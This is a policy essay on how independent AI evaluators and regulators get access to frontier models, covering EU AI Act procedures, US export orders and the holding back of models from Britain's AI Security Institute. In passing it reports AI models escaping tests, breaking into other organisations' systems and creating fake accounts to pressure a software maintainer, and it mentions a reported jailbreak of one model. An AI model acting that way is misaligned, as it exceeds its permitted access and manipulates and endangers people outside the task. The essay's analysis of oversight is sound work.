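Teams that controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a result of their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their sample is also small and based on public documents.

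The type of funding affected their ratings. They treated a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own money while it lasted, but free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider could withdraw them. By that standard, METR is partly dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic because they give it access and credits. Grants usually end with a project, however, and overseers need to keep testing as developers release new models.

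Government institutes can depend on each other in the same way. Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by a ten-member international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. For the July 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but a lead institute ran them and Kenya did not set the scoring. Kiswahili, which Kenya's staff were well qualified to judge, was among the languages in which automated scoring was least reliable.

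Canada, a rich country, also has no documented record of running models in any of the three tests, so lack of money does not fully explain this division of work. The documents don't show whether the two countries wanted these roles or had no choice. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the test, and be free to publish. They also want AI companies to offer renewable access lasting several years. An evaluator guaranteed several years of access would have less to lose from publishing a harsh finding early on.

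### A small field with close ties

The argument over evaluators' personal ties intensified after METR helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, September 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Critics also pointed to links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose supporters worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

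METR answered that it takes no money from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to evaluate its models. METR's reply about timing addresses the most serious charge, that an investigator had a spouse on the board of the organisation under investigation, but it doesn't settle who should work on the next investigation of OpenAI. METR could assign someone else, which is easier than finding a new organisation.

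Working on site could create new ties between auditors and a company's staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors with a badge and a desk start going to staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. Evaluators could try to stay independent and still have access to staff by keeping their office elsewhere, as the OCC's reviewers recommended for bank examiners, and coming in for interviews and tests, though they would probably hear less of what employees mention casually.

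Rotating auditors would help keep them from becoming too familiar with a developer, but it requires more evaluators than the field has. Suppose five organisations were qualified to assess a developer. If two had conflicts of interest and a third had just finished its term, only two would remain, and the developer could probably guess which to expect. Chiodo's standard would leave even fewer qualified evaluators, because an audit team would need an expert to match every role in the development team.

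Companies from outside the AI safety community could add to the supply of auditors. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems, but it does so for clients, which may again raise the question of who pays the auditor. Elon Musk has suggested that AI labs in the US and China review each other's models. The labs would have the skills and no wish to please the company under review, but they would benefit from finding fault with a rival and seeing its trade secrets. Curi reports that some people think the competition is too fierce for the idea to work.

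Brundage and colleagues suggest that smaller auditors combine their specialists in consortia. This would make it easier to put together a complete team. But if most of the qualified organisations joined the same consortium, few would be left to check its work.

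## European regulators that must ask another regulator

Public regulators do not depend on developers for contracts, and the law can give them a right to information that no private evaluator has. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates several such rights, but most of the authorities that hold them cannot demand information directly from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They have to ask another authority, which decides what to request from the company and what to pass on.

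The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and for AI systems, which are the products companies build with models. The strictest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" uses, including hiring. National regulators called market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules for systems. Under *Article 88*, only the European Commission may enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it leaves the work to its AI Office.

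The EU changed parts of this arrangement in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law meant to make the Act simpler to apply. The main routes are now:

| Who asks | Whom | What for | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights body | Market surveillance authority | Information and documents about a system | "Without undue delay" |
| Rights body | Market surveillance authority | Tests of a high-risk system | "A reasonable time" |
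| Market surveillance authority | The system's provider | Documents, datasets and, as a last resort, source code | None fixed |
| Market surveillance authority | AI Office | Information about a general-purpose model | 30 days |
| Market surveillance authority | AI Office | Action on a system that only the AI Office supervises | Four months to say whether it will act |
| Scientific panel | Commission | Information from a model's provider | None fixed |
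| AI Office | The model's provider | Documents, information and access to the model | Set in each request |

Rights bodies are public bodies, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, that enforce fundamental rights. The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who support the AI Office. A provider is the company that develops a model or system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one.

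### Documents, datasets and source code

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74* sets out what a market surveillance authority can get from the provider of a high-risk system. The provider must give it full access to the documentation and to the datasets used for training, validation and testing, as far as the authority needs them for its work. Where appropriate, the authority can use an API or other remote tools.

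Source code is harder to get. The authority has to make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks possible with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. The final rule allows this access despite Google's objections during the drafting. Article 74 does not mention a model's weights, which usually matter more than the code.

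For now, authorities can collect little with these powers. According to the Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, the main duties for hiring systems and most other high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Until then, the vendor of a hiring system doesn't have to draw up the technical documentation that the Act will require, so it can truthfully tell an authority that it has none.

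Some systems will be exempt for much longer. If a vendor puts a system on the market before that date, the high-risk rules apply only once the vendor significantly changes its design. The lawmakers explain that this exemption also covers new copies of an old design. A vendor that released a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore sell it to private employers for years without producing the documents. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

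The lawmakers justified the delay by citing late technical standards and countries that had been slow to set up their authorities. In a country without a working authority, rights bodies have nobody to send their requests to.

### Information about the underlying model

Many vendors build their systems on another company's model. Those that use the model through an API have never had its training data or internal test results, so they cannot give them to a regulator. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, an authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can send a reasoned request to the AI Office. It must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself.

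The AI Office then has to supply the information without delay, and within 30 days at most, but only what it considers relevant to whether the system breaks the Act. The AI Office knows the model, but the national authority, which knows the system and the complaint, has no say in what counts as relevant. The authority would have no easy way to tell what was missing. If the AI Office listed the documents it held back, with a reason for each, the authority could object.

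The 30 days are also tight if the AI Office doesn't already have the material, because it then has to ask the developer, which gets its own deadline. Article 75 sets no penalty for a late answer. If an authority in each of the 27 member states sent one request a month, the AI Office would have 324 a year to answer, on top of its own investigations. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the budget.

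National authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers over a model's developer when they need this for their own work, but the Commission does not have to agree.

### What the AI Office can demand

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the AI Office can directly ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information the office needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before sending a request, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. This could help the office ask for the right documents, but it also gives the company advance notice of the request.

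The AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act if the answers are insufficient or if it needs to investigate EU-wide risks. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission much broader access in such evaluations than most private evaluators have obtained. The Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. It can also ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", as Charnock and colleagues recommend for embedded evaluators. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation.

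The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, to keep the developer from watching their questions through its own API. However, a developer that secretly kept logs would be hard to catch. A secure enclave would add technical protection to this legal safeguard.

The Commission chooses any outside experts. The developer can object to an expert by giving reasons, but cannot veto the choice. When the Commission assesses experts' independence, it has to consider shared staff or resources and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have worked under agreements with leading developers in that time. The rule does not exclude them automatically, but if the Commission applied it strictly, it would have few experienced evaluators left.

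These rules address many of private evaluators' complaints about access. But they apply only when the Commission decides to use them, and a national authority or rights body cannot start an evaluation itself.

### Experts who depend on the Commission

The scientific panel has even less direct access. According to the European Commission's *Recital 163*, the panel gets information for its work by asking the Commission to require a developer to provide it. The panel must justify its request, and the Commission "may" then act on it.

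If the documents arrive, the AI Office controls who reads them. Under springlex's *Article 17 Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information* (2025), only the panel member in charge of the matter and the contributors appointed to it get access, through a secure channel and for a limited time, which they can ask to extend if they give good reasons. Restricting access protects trade secrets, but it prevents other panel members from checking how their colleagues interpreted the evidence.

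The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert has to describe the facts and the reasons for concern, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The panel may use information it has gathered on its own initiative, such as published research or tests through a public API. Gathering evidence could be difficult if the developer used the model only internally, because the best evidence would be in documents the panel could get only through the Commission. Even after an alert, the Commission can decide not to investigate.

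### Systems reserved for the AI Office

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive power over AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT falls into both categories. National authorities keep power over some sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts.

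The lawmakers wanted more coherent supervision, and there are good practical reasons for it. A small country's regulator would struggle to hire people who can examine an advanced model, and a company would otherwise face 27 versions of the same inquiry. But national authorities lose the power to investigate these providers on their own. An authority that suspects one of breaking the Act has to send the AI Office a reasoned request with the facts and the rules at issue. The office must take "utmost account" of the request, but it has up to four months to say whether it will act, and it must give reasons if it declines.

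Reports of serious incidents take a similar path. Providers of these systems report incidents involving high-risk uses to the AI Office, which forwards the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a provider based in Ireland sold a system that harmed people in Portugal, the AI Office would forward the report to the Irish authority, and the Portuguese authority would have to learn of the incident some other way.

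For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can send either a "simple request" for information or a binding decision. A company may ignore the former, but any answer it gives has to be correct. If it disobeys a binding decision, the office can impose a penalty for each day of delay of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion a year, the most it could pay is

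€50 billion / 365 × 5% ≈ €6.8 million a day

Officials can also inspect business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve its data. They can enter only premises in the EU, which limits the use of this power against developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose headquarters are in San Francisco. The office could still demand the records by decision.

The Commission enforces both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act against the largest platforms. According to the lawmakers' explanation of the Omnibus, it may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If officials obtained a document about ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act that showed a breach of the AI Act, they could therefore need OpenAI's consent to use it, or have to request it again under the AI Act.

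### How the Omnibus changed Article 77

The original wording of Article 77 let rights bodies request documents about high-risk systems and required them only to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the new wording, they have to send the request to that authority. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* sets the two versions side by side:

| | Wording of 2024 | Wording in force |
|---|---|---|
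| Role of the market surveillance authority | The rights body informs it of a request | It receives the request and grants access |
| What the rights body can ask for | Documentation | Information and documentation |
| Which uses are covered | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | No such limit |
| If the authority lacks the material | Not addressed | It requests the material from the provider or deployer where necessary |
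| Deadline | None | "Without undue delay" |

Rights bodies that rely on the AI Act must now go through another regulator. The direct route never came into use, because the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 77 was due to apply.

According to the lawmakers' explanation, rights bodies keep any powers they have under other EU or national laws to approach companies directly. For example, a data protection authority can order a company to provide information under the EU's data protection rules. The change matters most to equality bodies whose national law gives them no comparable power.

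The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) presented the amendments as simplifying how the Act is applied. In the final law, lawmakers described a single contact point as a way to strengthen cooperation between authorities and added a duty for both sides to help each other. The arrangement has advantages. A company gets one request for a document instead of several, and a market surveillance authority will usually know better which documents exist. The authority can also demand datasets, which the old Article 77 did not mention. An equality body with a small staff may prefer to have a stronger regulator ask on its behalf.

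Equality bodies, data protection authorities and civil society groups have good grounds to object to rights bodies having to go through another authority. The rights body has to wait for an authority with its own priorities, and "without undue delay" is a weak guarantee when that authority is short of staff. The Digital Services Act, by comparison, sets 15-day limits for disputes over researchers' requests. The authority also decides when it is "necessary" to ask the company for more information. If the authority is part of a government whose own use of AI is under investigation, the rights body may have to rely on colleagues of the people it is investigating.

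The final text protects the independence of rights bodies in general terms, but has no rule for what happens if an authority delays or refuses a request. A fixed deadline, with a right for rights bodies to go straight to the company after it passes, would meet most of these objections and keep the single contact point for ordinary cases.

### A complaint about a hiring system

Suppose that in 2028 an applicant with a Turkish surname loses out on an interview, while a friend with a very similar CV and a different surname gets one. The employer uses a screening system that a software vendor built on an American developer's model. Both the vendor and the employer are subject to the high-risk rules. The complaint could then take this course:

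1. The applicant complains to the national equality body, which asks the market surveillance authority for the system's documentation. It has to need the documents for its work.
2. The authority passes on what it holds or, where it finds this necessary, asks the vendor or employer for more. It must avoid undue delay but has no fixed deadline.
3. The documents describe how the vendor tested for bias but do not settle whether the system discriminates. The equality body sends a reasoned request for a technical test, and the authority has to organise one with its close involvement within a "reasonable time".
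4. The test shows that the system ranks identical CVs lower when they carry a Turkish surname. The vendor blames the model. The authority asks the developer for its internal bias tests, and the developer refuses.
5. The authority sends a reasoned request to the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.
6. If the AI Office does not have the bias tests, it requests them from the developer and sets a deadline. It passes its selection to the authority, which can then give the equality body access.

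Only one of these steps has a deadline in days. If the documents took eight weeks, the test three months and the AI Office its full 30 days, the equality body would wait

56 + 90 + 30 = 176 days

or nearly six months, without counting the time spent trying to persuade the developer.

The AI Office might also select the wrong material for the equality body. It has to judge what is relevant to the hiring system's compliance with the AI Act, whereas the equality body wants to know whether the employer discriminated against one applicant. For example, if the developer had updated its model since the rejection, the AI Office might send test results for the current version when the equality body needed results for the old one.

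Article 78 of the Act requires both the market surveillance authority and the equality body to protect the confidentiality of what they receive, including trade secrets. The applicant may need the evidence in court, but Article 77 does not specify how much of it the equality body could disclose there.

In a case like this, the test in step 3 is probably more useful than anything the AI Office could send. It requires only the system's output for identical CVs with different surnames, and Goyal and colleagues found that auditors of simple classifiers could estimate a fairness gap well from predictions alone. The equality body could use the test result against the employer without waiting for the developer. Information about the model would matter more for finding the cause and for protecting people who apply through other systems built on the same model.

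The route would change if the developer had made the screening system itself. The AI Office would then supervise the developer, while the national authority would still supervise the employer. The AI Office has the same role as a market surveillance authority for such systems, so the equality body could presumably send its request there, but this is not explicit in Article 77. If the national authority asked for an investigation instead, it could wait four months for a decision on whether to open one.

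### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Private evaluators have no right of access under the articles described so far. The access they can expect comes mainly from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The Omnibus describes such codes as having limited legal effect, because signing one does not create a presumption that a company complies.

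The version published in July 2025 asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for serious risks, in addition to doing their own tests. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal because the field is so small, and a developer that offered evaluators poor terms would meet it more easily.

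Once a model is on the market, signatories should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, its reasoning text, and a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. They may not delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the findings would itself increase the danger.

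These publication terms are better than many evaluators have obtained by contract. OpenAI's contract excerpts, for example, require evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing. But the 30-day limit is in the Code's rules on monitoring after release, so it does not clearly protect an evaluator who tests a model before release. Developers also publish their own criteria for choosing evaluators, and words such as "adequate" leave them discretion over how many to admit. The AI Office can ask how they have used this discretion, and has begun to.

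### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies.

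Their title was "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading. A company may decline a simple request about an AI system, but under Article 91 the developer of a general-purpose model "shall supply" what the Commission asks for.

In October, the public learned that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received information requests. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the German news agency dpa-AFX, linked the requests to cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. Euronews followed on 14 October with *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. The Euronews article concerned two incidents from the summer: the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which one of Anthropic's newer models entered the systems of three other organisations without permission.

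Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged those documents insufficient. Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". These are largely the subjects on which METR and other evaluators have found it hardest to get complete evidence. Unlike private evaluators, the AI Office can now demand answers under threat of a fine. It is unclear from public reports whether the October stories concerned the August requests or later ones. The companies' answers remain confidential.

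The requests may also show where the AI Office's powers end. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and it exempts research and testing before a model's release. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. A company could argue that a model in such a test is not yet on the market, or that the test is exempt research.

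The Commission could reply that developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce serious risks, and that a test that ends in an attack on another company is evidence of how well they do so. That argument is stronger if the model involved is already on sale or closely related to one that is. If the argument failed, the AI Office would again have to rely on what developers chose to disclose about models they use only internally. National authorities and rights bodies would be no better off, because they depend on the AI Office for information about models.

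## Governments that control other agencies' access and reports

The AI Office can at least fine a developer that withholds information, but Britain's AISI has no such power. It has tested leading models before release because developers volunteered them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

AISI therefore needs agreement from the developer and, in effect, from the government where the developer is based. If the US government asks OpenAI to keep a model from AISI, OpenAI can comply without breaking British law. If OpenAI ignores the request, it risks a dispute with a government that can restrict its exports. The US government can therefore decide whether and when British testers see a model, although it has no authority over them.

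The order of testing matters because tests before release have a deadline:

days left for the second reviewer = days between handover and release − days the first reviewer takes

An executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the US government access to models up to 30 days before release, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Suppose a developer handed over a model 30 days ahead and the US insisted on finishing its tests before AISI began. If US officials took 25 days, AISI would have five days before release. If they took all 30, AISI would get the model when customers did. AISI would lose no time if both governments tested at once.

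### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. One of the models, Fable 5, was on general sale. The other, Mythos 5, had unusual hacking ability and was available only to approved organisations. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

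A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the letter contained no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak of Fable 5. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

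This account comes from Anthropic, which had just lost two products, and officials may have known more than they told the company. But Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted that power to be based on a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) reported that by 27 June the government had cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. The government later lifted the restrictions. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

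Anthropic's statement mentions no exception for overseers. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, alongside the US government and several private groups. After Anthropic switched the model off, AISI's testers presumably could not use it to check the jailbreak that worried the US government, although they already knew the safeguards well.

### ENISA's wait for Mythos

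The order also cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic had promised it access to Mythos 5 in about June, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

Anthropic had earlier given about 200 organisations a version called Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of them kept it throughout, including Cisco and Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems. An organisation's access therefore depended partly on which version it had received, not only on how well it could be trusted with the model.

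The European Commission confirmed in September that ENISA had access. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported on 10 September, 90 days after the order, that the agency was testing the model. Nine days earlier, Anthropic had launched the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not access.

It is hard to tell how much of the wait was due to the order. The negotiations took five months, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), so they began about two months before the order. They also continued for more than two months after Washington began to relax it. Anthropic, the EU or both may have caused part of the delay. By then, ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that Washington was not keeping every powerful American model from the EU.

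ENISA is testing Mythos 5 as a tool for finding software vulnerabilities, so the delay probably mattered more to European defenders than to anyone checking Anthropic's conduct. The EU's AI Office is responsible for that kind of check and can demand access by law. But if a US export order forbade that access, the developer would have to break one of the two laws.

### Britain loses and regains early access

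Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported the following week that Anthropic had not submitted the model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) before release, although US testing organisations had received it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) relays the story and notes that Anthropic had never bypassed AISI before.

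Anthropic's announcement confirmed that only US organisations had the model. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. The Cabinet Office would say only that AISI was still working closely with companies, including Anthropic.

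At this point, the omission could have been Anthropic's own decision. AISI tested Astra in the week OpenAI released it, even though OpenAI rated that model's hacking ability "critical". *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that UK commentators worried about protectionism among US developers. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears that only the US government would review the most advanced models.

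On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless US officials had already finished testing Astra or the policy was newer than the official implied.

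*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three two days before Politico's story. AISI could presumably still have opened an ordinary account, but customers don't get versions without safeguards, which developers have given AISI in the past.

The hold did not last long. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed on 12 October that AISI would keep its early access. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change.

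The evidence for these events varies a good deal:

| Event | On the record | From unnamed sources, or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic stated that only US organisations had the model; AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access | Whether Washington had asked for this |
| The White House asked both companies to wait | Nobody by name | Politico's sources, a senior US official and a British official who spoke to Bloomberg |
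| The companies complied | Both declined to comment | Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far |
| The White House dropped the request | Narayan, for the British government | Trump's representatives and both companies had not responded to Reuters |

The request is fairly well established, since officials of both governments described it. The terms of the reversal are much less certain. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), US developers can again give Britain models before release without coming into conflict with the administration. This leaves open whether AISI may test alongside US officials or only after them. If AISI has to wait, it could formally regain early access but have only a few days to test.

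Narayan was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but cautious about how long the arrangement would last. The minister said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain was also preparing to push for international AI rules. Binding rules could give AISI a firmer claim to model access than a minister's lobbying can.

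### An unpublished framework

The hold on AISI was one of several cases in which the US government influenced who could use a new model. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported. OpenAI then offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Sam Altman told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model".

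In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval to add organisations to their early-access programmes. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* attributes the claim to two unnamed people. Quartz (2026) reports that a White House official denied it to reporters, saying that "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

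The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A company may not feel free to refuse a legally voluntary request, especially a few weeks after another company had to switch off two models. Altman's memo reads as if he had agreed to something he didn't want.

The June executive order was supposed to formalize this through a voluntary framework under which the government could review models before release. An earlier draft had reportedly set the review period at 90 days instead of 30. On 4 August, officials briefed invited companies on the finished framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three people familiar with the discussions as saying that officials did not plan to publish it.

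The public therefore knows its contents only in outline. Axios expected it to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, non-disclosure and the risk of insider leaks. The order classifies the process for measuring models' hacking ability. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that reviews would apply only to closed models.

The framework allows certain "trusted partners" early access to models. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as one. With a published answer, AISI would have known whether it qualified. Instead, Britain seems to have found out seven weeks later, from a request to two American companies.

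### CAISI stops publishing

The US government has a testing institute within the Commerce Department. Officials recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 it had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

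In June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the executive order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report. CAISI could still test models and share the results within the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

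White House spokeswoman Liz Huston responded that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the pause. Later events support the Journal's account. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and the reports had not resumed by November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

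The Information then reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the report, including a White House official's explanation that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI.

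In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials said CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISI. The two stories rely on unnamed sources and agree on the direction of the change, but they differ on how formal it is. An informal arrangement would be harder for Congress or a court to examine because there may be no document setting out who can direct CAISI's staff.

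CAISI is also poorly placed to resist pressure. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. A director who started in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of its parent institute has also served as CAISI's acting director.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press story gives no example of this happening. But outsiders would find it difficult to detect, because they have no published CAISI findings to compare with a model's later behaviour. They face the same difficulty when contracts let developers block evaluators' reports.

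If the reports are all correct, Cairncross's office asked developers to withhold models from Britain's AISI, helped stop its American counterpart, CAISI, from publishing, and is now gaining authority over CAISI's senior staff. The public would then learn little about a new model from CAISI and could learn about it from AISI only on terms set by the US government.

### Security reasons for going first and staying silent

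The White House wants to make sure that US systems are secure before developers share models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This reason is serious because Mythos Preview identified thousands of software vulnerabilities, and a government that gets such a model first can find and repair holes in its own networks before anyone else has the means to find them. Each additional tester also adds staff, accounts and computers from which someone could steal a model or its results.

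Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). No one was harmed. This incident is not among the reported reasons for the September request. It would also be a weak argument for testing only in America, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from one of OpenAI's own tests.

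There are also good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on which model is best at hacking power stations would help attackers choose one. Test questions lose their value once they are public. According to the Wall Street Journal, the order to pause CAISI's reports came amid growing concern about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

These arguments support a time-limited head start and keeping test questions and dangerous details secret. They offer much less support for withholding the framework's ordinary rules. An attacker would gain nothing from knowing how many days a review may take, whether Britain is a trusted partner, or how a developer can contest a decision. CAISI could also publish its overall conclusions about a model without the methods of attack, as METR published its conclusions about Anthropic's research without the evidence Anthropic had redacted.

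### Objections from allies, companies and campaigners

Like the United States, its allies need to repair their systems. Narayan said in October that two pilot projects had used advanced AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in British government systems. A delay meant to protect American networks leaves British ones exposed if a model reaches attackers before British officials can use it, for instance through theft or a rival release.

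A second institute can also catch what the first one missed. Suppose that each of two institutes has a 30% chance of overlooking a particular dangerous flaw, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that both overlook it is

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%

If only one institute tests before release, the chance stays at 30%. Real institutes use similar methods and would tend to miss some of the same things, so the benefit of a second institute would be smaller than in this example. It would still be odd to give up that benefit when the institute that has to wait has about eight times the budget of the American one.

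Companies outside the White House meetings complain instead that they have not seen the review's rules. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies would not volunteer under those conditions. The invited companies could plan their releases around the rules, while a smaller competitor might not learn of a requirement until after it had committed to a launch date. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

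Thierer's criticism is strongest where companies have come to find voluntary cooperation hard to refuse, as seems to have happened with GPT-5.6. It would be weaker if companies could skip a review without repercussions, but only people who have read the framework can judge whether they can.

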